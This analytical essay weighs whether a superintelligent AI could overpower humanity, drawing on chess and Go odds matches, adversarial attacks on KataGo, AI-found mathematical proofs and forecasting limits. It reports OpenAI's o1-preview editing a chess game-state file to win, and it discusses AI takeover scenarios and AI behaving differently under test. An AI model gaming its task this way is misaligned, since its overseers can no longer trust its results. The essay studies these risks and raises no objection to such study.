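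Let *n* be the number of civilizations that have built advanced AI close enough and early enough for us to see the results, and let *p* be each one's chance of producing something that visibly remakes its surroundings. If the cases are independent, the chance that we see no such change is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* at 1,000 and *p* at only 1%, that chance is about 1 in 23,000, so either *p* is tiny or *n* is small.

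Kruel's objection requires *p* to be tiny, but *n* could easily be zero. Life may very rarely begin, or very rarely develop radio and computers. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, works through the scientific uncertainty about each step and finds a substantial probability that humans are alone in the observable universe. If we are, we would expect silence however dangerous AI may be.

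A selection effect could also help explain the silence. Suppose a machine civilization spreads at 99% of the speed of light from a starting point a million light-years away. Its first light reaches us only about 10,000 years before it does. People have had telescopes for about 400 years, so we would be unlikely to be looking during that interval, and after the civilization arrived, nobody would be here to look. This reply works only for very fast expansion. A slower wave would be visible for much longer, so the silence is evidence against there being many slower waves nearby.

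Finally, a benevolent superintelligence, or a species that simply liked to travel, might also remake the stars, so the silence of the sky counts against them as much as against hostile machines. The silence also bears on only some of the dangers. The lethal reading of the argument requires the takeover of only one planet. A machine could destroy the people who built it and then stay at home, break down or run out of things to do, and astronomers elsewhere would see no sign of it.

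## Chess and Go

Chess and Go players can measure how much better one player is than another, because both games have fixed rules, clear results and millions of recorded matches. Both also have computer players far above the human level. This makes them easier to study than the conquistadors and the Incas, since nobody knows how much smarter the conquistadors were, or whether they were smarter at all. If a wide enough gap in ability brought unlimited power, there should be some sign of it in the scores.

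### Ratings

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *D* points above the opponent's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

With equal ratings, this comes to 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. So the first 400 points add 0.41 to the expected score, the next 400 add 0.08, and the 400 after that add less than 0.01. The score approaches 1 but never exceeds it, because a win is the best possible result in chess.

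The best engines are already on the flat part of this curve. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* puts the rating of Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, above 3,600, and that of the top-rated human, Magnus Carlsen, at 2,833. A player with that lead should score about 0.99 points a game. This figure is rough, because engines and humans earn their ratings mostly in separate pools. But even an engine rated a thousand points higher could gain only about one more point per hundred games against Carlsen.

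A smarter player has less to gain against a good enough defender. Nobody has solved chess, but Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* notes that the vast majority of games between engines end in draws, and so do correspondence games in which the players may consult engines. This suggests that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, a superintelligence that started from the normal position would probably draw most of its games against software that anyone can download, or against a human who copied the software's moves. A smarter agent's advantage therefore depends on its opponents' tools as well as their intelligence.

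A much stronger opponent is still dangerous. In chess, the most a player can win is the game, but if the loser's survival were at stake, an expected score of 0.99 would be enough for the winner. The limit therefore counts against reading "arbitrarily large" literally, but not against reading it as "large enough to be lethal".

### A game with an extra move

Every zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, has the same kind of ceiling. In matching pennies, for example, Rose and Colin each show a coin at the same moment. Rose wins 1 from Colin if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they don't. Either player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. The game's value to Rose, the highest average she can guarantee whatever Colin does, is therefore 0.

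Now suppose that Rose thinks of a third move, which pays 0.5 whichever coin Colin shows. Rose's payoffs are then:

| | Colin shows heads | Colin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Rose shows heads | 1 | −1 |
| Rose shows tails | −1 | 1 |
| Rose plays the new move | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rose can guarantee 0.5 by always playing the new move. She can't guarantee more, because if Colin chooses at random with equal chances, the first two rows average 0 and the third gives her 0.5. The value has risen from 0 to 0.5, so in this small case a wider range of actions brings more power, as premise 5 says. An extra row can never lower the value, since Rose can ignore it, but the value can't exceed the largest number in the table. If Rose thought of a million more moves and none gave her more than 1, the value would still be at most 1.

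Rose could also win the full 1 every time without new moves, by predicting which coin Colin will show. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) defines a decisive strategic advantage as having effective countermeasures against every move the opponents could make. In matching pennies, Rose already has a countermeasure to each of Colin's moves and only needs to know which one he will make.

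Colin's options matter as well. If Colin can decline to play, the table gets a third column of zeros, and the value falls back to 0 despite Rose's new move. In a contest like this, most of the weaker side's hope lies in options like this one, which it can lose by waiting too long.

Outside zero-sum games, an extra option can hurt its owner. Suppose that a lender and a borrower would each gain 1 from a loan. Then the borrower finds a way to run off with the money, in which case the borrower would gain 2 and the lender would lose 1. A lender who knows this will refuse the loan, and both will get nothing. Humans and AI systems could also both gain from working together, so an obvious ability to cheat might leave a machine worse off. But if people don't know about the ability, because they can't conceive of how the machine might cheat them, they will go on working with it.

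### Playing without a knight

An AI that took on humanity would start with far fewer resources than its opponents, so how much can skill make up for? Chess players can measure this by playing at odds, which means that the stronger side begins without one or more of its pieces. The Leela project has arranged many such games since 2024:

| Date | Opponent | Leela gave up | Pace | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
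| March 2024 | David Navara | a knight | fast | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | a knight | fast | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | a knight | slow | 3.5–4.5 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a knight | blitz | 14–2 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | a rook | slow | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | a queen for a knight | blitz | 14–20 |

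Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, yet Navara won easily and Liang lost badly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the project had replaced Leela's regular network between the two matches with one specialised for games at odds. Other top grandmasters then did about as badly as Liang. So beating a weaker player from a bad position seems to be partly a separate skill from playing good chess, and a machine can be superhuman at chess for years before anyone trains that skill.

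Nakamura is one of the strongest blitz players in the world. According to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura expected the bigger handicap of a rook to make more difference than it did. He did draw a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which gives players even less time than blitz.

The weaker player benefits greatly from time to think. Benjamin, a former US champion, was 60 and no longer among the elite, but he had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved almost instantly. VnExpress reports that he won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a long-standing weakness of chess engines. He lost one game and drew the other five. A post in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* called the final game a miracle draw for Leela.

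Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, playing without one rook, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against humans with an average rating of 2,166. The event, held on 29 November 2025, allowed each player 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, but Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games going at once. In every game a human won, a checking engine scored the human's moves at 97% accuracy or higher. In blitz games at the same odds, Leela has scored about 75% against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Its blitz results correspond to a rating about 600 points higher than its results in Jerusalem.

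The project estimates from these games that, in slow games, a player rated about 2,600 would break even against Leela at knight odds, and a player rated about 2,400 would break even at rook odds. If Leela's rating with all its pieces is about 3,600, starting without a knight lowers its rating by roughly 1,000 points and starting without a rook by roughly 1,200. Starting without one piece therefore roughly cancels a lead in skill far greater than any human champion has had over the other grandmasters, provided that the opponent is a strong player with time to think.

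Leela's skill can make up for a larger loss of material when its opponents have little time. In March 2026 the project offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen for one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Xiong came out ahead. Leela kept the positions closed, and its opponents often failed to win endgames in which they were "only" about a piece up.

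But skill can't overcome every disadvantage. A player with only a king can't win, however clever, because a lone king can't give checkmate. A newly built AI's disadvantage against humanity looks closer to having only a king than to missing a rook. Chess pieces never change sides, though, whereas Cortés recruited nearly all his army after he landed. An AI that can win people over or earn money can likewise improve on its starting position.

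### Two stones ahead of KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board wins. A weaker player can start with extra stones already in place. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points, in three games against KataGo, the strongest Go program.

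The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had suggested a human might need six stones, and that many experts would have called a single win a success. Shin won the match 2–1. He warned that he still couldn't confidently say he would beat KataGo consistently at two stones. He also said that the program doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Leela's odds network was built for that situation, and a KataGo trained for handicap games might do better at the same handicap.

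The first game illustrates premise 3 well. KataGo's second move was one that humans rarely play. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes Shin as saying that the move may have lost the program about a point but made a month of preparation useless. A stronger player can get outside its opponent's preparation without a brilliant move, as long as it handles what follows better than the opponent does.

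In the second game, KataGo opened with a long, intricate sequence that Shin knew. He followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, and by then a quarter of the board was settled. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* points out that this left less room for complications, and Shin won by 4.5 points. He still couldn't foresee KataGo's moves, but an unforeseen move could hurt him in fewer places. He won the third game by 11.5 points.

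### The circular trap

Shin needed a head start and some of the best Go a human can play to beat KataGo, but other people have beaten it without a head start while playing very badly.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the numbers inside the network, but it could run the network on any position. It played early, weaker versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as its results improved.

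The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely. The researchers then attacked the repaired program with a new adversary, which found a weakness that nobody has fixed as easily. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

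KataGo's strength depends on its number of visits, a measure of how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, which would take a powerful home computer more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

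Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating for each player can fit all the results. By the Elo formula, the adversary's score of 97.3% would put it about 620 points above KataGo, which is far above every human. But the amateurs' wins would put them above the adversary.

Matching pennies shows how this can happen. Suppose that Colin shows heads 60% of the time. Rose can then win an average of 0.2 per round by always showing heads. This is the best strategy against Colin, but a bad one in general, because anyone who notices it can win every round by showing tails. In game theory, a player's exploitability is the amount by which the best reply to that player beats the value of the game. A player can be excellent against nearly everyone and still be very exploitable, if few opponents have found the right reply.

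Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used the trap without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. In one game he gave it a nine-stone head start and still won. A human professional with that advantage would be practically certain to beat any opponent. Other players have since used the trap against several other Go programs.

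So a wide lead in ability doesn't make an agent unbeatable, even in a game where each side's only aim is to beat the other. This is a problem for the asymmetry argument, which tends to treat the smarter side as smarter everywhere. But the people who beat KataGo had advantages that they might lack against a superintelligence. They could practise against an exact copy as often as they liked, and the copy never learned from its defeats. They also needed a machine to find the trap, which enthusiasts and professionals had missed in about three years of using KataGo.

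An AI's builders do have such a copy, and they can also look inside it. They could search for its weaknesses before releasing it, but this would help only if it behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere. KataGo does, because it doesn't distinguish tests from other games. A machine could also use the method against people. Human minds presumably have blind spots too, and a machine with enough practice might find some of them, though it can't replay the same unsuspecting person a million times.

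### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the improved program it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

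- **More practice on the trap.** The official program had continued with such training, but a new adversary beat its May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games, at a lower level of search, with a different trick. KataGo would give away two stones, apparently counting on a recapture that the rule against repeating a position forbade.
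- **An arms race.** The researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few percent of games to attacks it had seen. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.
- **A different kind of network.** They built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, in case the older type was to blame. An adversary beat it in 78% of games.

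The defences did make attacks require more resources, and the paper suggests that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work. It names self-play as a likely cause of the weakness, because a program that plays only itself may never explore the positions in which it goes wrong. Humans find all the variants of the trap about equally easy to avoid once somebody has explained it, whereas KataGo had to learn them almost one by one.

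The second trick is harder for people to copy, but the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a March 2024 game in which Pelrine used it to beat KataGo set to one visit per move.

KataGo moved to transformers in summer 2026, and *Transformers are here*, from the Go service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The earlier transformer failed, which suggests that changing the design alone won't have removed the trap. However, the newest official network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is two years older than the new ones, and only attacking those could settle the question.

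These failures also bear on step 8 of the asymmetry argument. They happened even though Go has exact rules and a clear definition of winning, and the defenders knew exactly which mistake they wanted to remove. A designer who wants a machine to stay benevolent in every situation it may meet has a much vaguer goal. If superhuman machines keep hidden flaws, they will be easier to fight but also riskier to trust.

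### Closed games and rich domains

Defenders of the asymmetry argument can reply that chess and Go are the wrong test of whether intelligence can give unlimited power. Both are closed games, in which the rules determine every legal move and both sides know the rules. The real world is a rich domain in Arbital's sense, and nobody knows all its rules. The proof that Rose can't get more than 1 requires knowing the whole payoff table. A table for the real world may have rows that no human has thought of, with payoffs no human has estimated.

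Even a board game limits players to a fixed set of options only while they keep to its rules. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, reported a milder case in 2025. It told several AI models to beat a strong chess engine and let them run commands on the computer. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the state of the game to give itself a winning position.

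This reply refutes the argument that humans are safe because there is a limit to how well chess can be played. But ruling out such a limit in the real world doesn't show that a smarter AI could do much better than the limit would allow, and not knowing the rules handicaps the smarter side too. KataGo became superhuman by playing millions of games in a perfect simulation of Go, which required only computing. Nobody has a perfect simulation of a war or an economy, so an agent that wants to learn the hidden rules of the world has to try things out, which may attract attention.

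Takahashi adds that more computing power often brings only a logarithmic gain. In a typical chess position a player has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every line would need about 35 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. A thousandfold increase would let it look about two moves further, counting each side's moves separately. Real engines ignore most lines and do far better, but the difficulty remains in any problem where possibilities multiply. Takahashi concludes that a slight lead over other agents isn't enough for dominance. To be sure of staying dominant, an agent would need a lead of several orders of magnitude and the ability to predict the whole system around it, including disturbances from the environment.

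That is a high standard, because meeting it would make victory certain. A machine could be lethal with much less, just as Leela wins many games from objectively lost positions. Takahashi also allows that an agent might gain a temporary lead by luck and make it permanent before the others caught up. Board games offer little evidence about this, since the players set up the pieces again after every game. Shin lost the first game to KataGo, learned from it and won the match, but people who lost control of a superintelligence might not get another chance.

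## Mathematics discovered by AI

Mathematics has rules as strict as those of chess, but a mathematician can bring in new concepts and methods at any point, as long as each step follows from the ones before. In 2026 AI systems overtook human experts at finding proofs. Mathematics is therefore a good test of the claims in premises 2 to 4 that a more flexible agent can conceive of more, that weaker agents can't prepare for what they can't conceive, and that no upper limit is close.

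### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …. Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the usual estimate of how many primes lie below *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is about 38,000 too high, which is less than the square root of a trillion, a million.

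Nobody proved the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it but had improved a related bound. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

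The work took around six weeks, according to Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle*. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov relied on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He warned that his account of Claude's parts, which he took from a machine-written summary, might make no sense.

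This supports premise 2, although a human expert chose the direction. OpenAI's October 2026 release is a cleaner test. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, a single model tried about 4,000 open problems, mostly with one prompt each, and produced 372 families of results. The model's range was much wider than any mathematician's, but it had plenty of gaps, at least with the modest effort OpenAI put in.

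It's less clear that the AI systems had thoughts of a kind that people can't have. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) surveys the first reactions and cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hardly anyone has mastered all of that, so Claude's advantage may have been mostly breadth and speed, which is closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to the strong kind. This hardly matters for premise 2, because a plan that would take people another century to find is, in practice, outside their range.

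The proof fits premise 3 less well. Nobody could conceive of it in advance, but mathematicians had prepared for it because they knew what result to expect. Large parts of number theory consist of theorems that assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof also covers one standard version of that hypothesis, so the theorems that need only that version immediately stopped depending on an unproved assumption.

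### Finding a proof and checking one

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2^67 − 1. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding those two factors. A patient person can check the multiplication in a few minutes.

The Riemann proof has the same feature on a much larger scale. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but no version that people could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. This check doesn't require any ideas about prime numbers. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

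According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the release, the proof met four criteria: the formal statement was the real Riemann hypothesis, the code compiled, the code proved exactly that statement, and the proof was valid. The volunteers didn't have to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic. Two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, and the volunteers ran the checks on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

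Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the full proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds and another in about 28 minutes, both on large computers. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both versions passed all of his checks.

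So people who fail to think of a plan may still be able to assess it once they see it. Yudkowsky's 11th-century householder could neither invent an air conditioner nor assess a sketch of one. Mathematicians failed to find the AI's ideas themselves, but they had a simple tool for checking them. If people can use a machine's ideas only after checking them, a wide gap in ability is much less dangerous.

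But this works only if people can say exactly what they want to check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the Riemann hypothesis was stated in a couple of lines of Lean before anyone had a proof. Nobody can state "this plan will leave humanity better off" that precisely, which also makes it harder to check whether an AI is Friendly.

The proposal must also come with evidence that is easier to check than to find. A novice can follow a forced checkmate in three moves, but if Kasparov plays a quiet move and says it is the best one, the novice can't quickly confirm it. Ordinary mathematical prose is somewhere between these two cases. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres reports that readers found problems in it within hours,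 but they used AI models to do so.

Readers who check one claim in a document can also miss what else it contains. In November 2026 OpenAI published a long paper on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one intermediate step answered a different question, which had been open since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced this result, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had seen its importance. Lean, a proof checker, didn't reveal it because it confirms only the theorem it is given, not what else the proof implies. A dangerous step in a long and useful plan could go unnoticed in the same way.

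Finally, the Riemann case is good evidence about advice from a smarter machine but weak evidence about attacks by one, because people can check a plan only if someone shows it to them. A mathematician wants other people to see a proof, whereas an opponent has every reason to hide its plans until it is too late to respond.

The ability to check proofs reliably may also help explain why AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. A plan to take over a country can't be tested in that sense, though some parts of it can, such as breaking into a copy of a computer system.

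### Wrong about what is impossible

People who can't predict what a stronger agent will do might still list what it can't do and prepare for the rest. The 2026 results show how reliable such a list is.

To multiply two *n*-digit numbers, schoolchildren multiply every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications. Murtagh (2026) writes in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that mathematicians believed for millennia that this was the fastest method. In 1960 a 23-year-old student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster one.

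To work out 23 × 41, the school method needs four products (2 × 4, 2 × 1, 3 × 4 and 3 × 1). Karatsuba's method needs three, which are 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. Subtracting 8 and 3 from 25 leaves 14, which is the number of tens, so the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. Longer numbers can be split in half repeatedly, using the same trick at every stage. For two numbers of 1,024 digits, this takes 3^10 small products, or about 59,000, instead of 4^10, or about a million.

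By 2019 mathematicians had reduced the number of steps required to about *n* log *n*, and experts widely believed that no method could do better. In October 2026 OpenAI published a better one. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), gives the new number of steps as roughly *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999, where the number of nines is approximate. Aaronson knew of no practical use for the method. It matters because it broke a supposed limit, and nobody can tell from the old belief how much further the number of steps might fall.

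Other expert beliefs turned out to be wrong in the same few weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption used in hundreds of papers that certain problems are too hard to solve quickly.

Experts had also expected things that turned out to be impossible. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n* to some power, and many researchers were sure that the best possible power was 2, or arbitrarily close to it. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. With *n* at 10,000 and constants ignored, the school method takes 10^12 steps, the best possible method takes 10^9, and the hoped-for method would have taken 10^8. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he never shared his colleagues' extreme confidence in 2,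 because he saw no strong argument for it.

Experts were also often right. They had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true. They had also been sure that random choices don't let a computer solve more problems with very little memory, and OpenAI's October release included a proof of that. Nobody had proved the beliefs that failed, and none of the new results contradicts a theorem. Those beliefs rested on decades of unsuccessful searching by clever people, which is evidence about the people as well as the problem.

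Most of the ciphers that protect bank accounts and private messages rely on problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and Aaronson expects some of the coming algorithms to break ciphers now in use. Breaking a cipher this way needs only a computer, so a new idea could give an AI power without any new enabling technology.

### Limits that bind every agent

Some entries on the list of impossibilities have proofs, and one of the new proofs concerns the Fourier transform. The transform takes *n* measurements of a signal, such as a sound, and calculates the strength of each of *n* frequencies in it. Calculating these directly takes about *n*² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about *n* log *n*.

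On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that about *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough to compute the Fourier transform and that no method can use fewer, apart from very small extra powers of the logarithm. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the theorem applies to linear circuits, where each gate multiplies two available values by constants and adds the results. The number of operations is the number of gates. The proof converts any circuit into a matrix with a simple structure, and shows that a circuit for the Fourier transform cannot produce this structure unless it has at least about *n*√(log *n*) gates.

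Suppose that *n* is 2^20, or about a million. Taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, the costs are:

| Method | Operations per element | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform (1965) | 20 | about 21 million |
| Proved minimum (2026) | about 4.5 | about 4.7 million |

Cooley and Tukey's method cut the work by a factor of about 52,000. Any later method that uses a linear circuit can cut it further by a factor of at most about 4.5, whether a student or a superintelligence finds it. Even for *n* = 2^80, which is more than a trillion trillion measurements, that limit is only about 9.

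So premise 4 fails for this task. It can still hold for the world as a whole, since a limit on one task is little evidence of how many other tasks there are. The theorem also covers only one way of measuring computational work, which leaves out the time a real computer spends moving data. And an agent that wants a medical image rather than a Fourier transform might take fewer measurements or use a different kind of scanner.

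Other proved limits are broader. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to build a second program that gets the verdict on itself and then does the opposite, making the verdict wrong. Extra intelligence doesn't help, because the proof applies however the deciding program works. Chaos also limits forecasting, and that limit depends on how accurately an agent can measure the present.

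Weaker agents can sometimes build a defence on such limits. In the one-time pad, a sender turns a message into bits and adds to each one a bit from a secret random key, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Whatever the original bit was, the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so someone who intercepts the encrypted message learns nothing about the original except its length, however intelligent they are. This is a counterexample to the strongest form of premise 3, since the sender doesn't need to imagine any method of attack. But the proof holds only if the key is random, stays secret and is used only once, so a smarter opponent would try to get the key instead, for example by bribing the clerk who keeps it.

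### Universal explainers and closed minds

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that has an explanation. He draws on the theory of computing, in which a universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way, because they can create and criticise explanations of any subject, and can add speed and memory with paper and machines. He considers the claim that something explicable lies forever beyond human understanding no better than an appeal to the supernatural. If he is right, people could in principle understand anything a superintelligence thinks of.

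The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if that mind can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys are closed to the theory of electrons, and McGinn thinks humans may be closed to the explanation of consciousness. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that monkeys can't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people can at least ask about consciousness. That is a real difference, but someone may understand a question without ever being able to understand its answer.

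So far, the mathematics of 2026 fits Deutsch's view better. When OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, Aaronson's wife Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof for most of her career. She described part of the argument as "some alien craziness", but with an AI model helping her through the paper, she could already say roughly how that part worked. Still, these systems learned mathematics from human writing, so they are poor evidence about a mind that formed its concepts in some other way.

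Even if Deutsch is right, agents still differ in speed, memory and working time. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line of Alpöge's proof, eight hours a day, every day, would need about 16 years to read it, but less than a month to read the short version. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge acknowledged that much of the original length was unnecessary. The length of a machine's output can therefore make its ideas seem much further beyond us than they are. But Anthropic's staff had to work with Claude for another five days to discover that the proof could be so much shorter.

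Premise 3 requires only that people fail to understand a plan in time, so it doesn't depend on McGinn's closure. A universal explainer who needs a year to understand an attack that takes a week would still lose. Deutsch would reply that people can also use machines to think faster, but that depends on whether the machines would help them or work against them. Moshkovitz could safely use an AI system to study an AI's proof because Lean could check the theorem independently, but someone using one AI to interpret another's plans might have no comparable check.

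Mathematicians had already been arguing about how much a solution is worth without understanding. In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. James Maynard, also a Fields medalist, was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

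The distinction is also relevant to premise 2. People who have only checked a proof learn one fact, but if they understand it they also gain methods for reaching further results. Aaronson thinks mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the October papers once they understood them. Until then, the machines' range grows much faster than people's. Rubinstein, who checked the Riemann proof within a day of its release, has written a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The guide's 22 November draft still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

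## Forecasting weather and human affairs

To control events, an agent usually has to predict the results of its actions. The asymmetry argument assumes that a smarter agent will predict them better, and premise 4 implies that no limit on this improvement is close. Weather forecasting may be close to such a limit, because nobody can measure the current state of the atmosphere perfectly.

### How small errors grow

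In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers from a printout, which had rounded them from six decimal places to three. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two looked nothing alike. Scientists call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, or the butterfly effect.

Suppose that a forecast starts with a small error *d*, which grows to *d* × e^(*kt*) after *t* days. The constant *k* measures how fast errors grow. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance *D*, it lasts for

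*T* = (1/*k*) ln(*D*/*d*).

If errors double every two days, for example, *k* is about 0.35. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate then extends the forecast by (ln 1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. A further thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10^55 times as accurate, and no thermometer could be that accurate, however clever its designer.

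The atmosphere may be even harder to predict, because the smallest disturbances grow fastest. If halving the measurement error extends the forecast by a day, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before, all the improvements together can never add more than two days. In 1969 Lorenz argued that something like this happens in the atmosphere, so that even nearly perfect measurements wouldn't extend forecasts past a fixed limit.

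Meteorologists usually put the limit on useful weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 study of an early climate model in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates are a little longer. One study found that cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would give useful forecasts for about 15 days outside the tropics, and averaging many forecasts may extend this to about 23 days.

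### What AI has added

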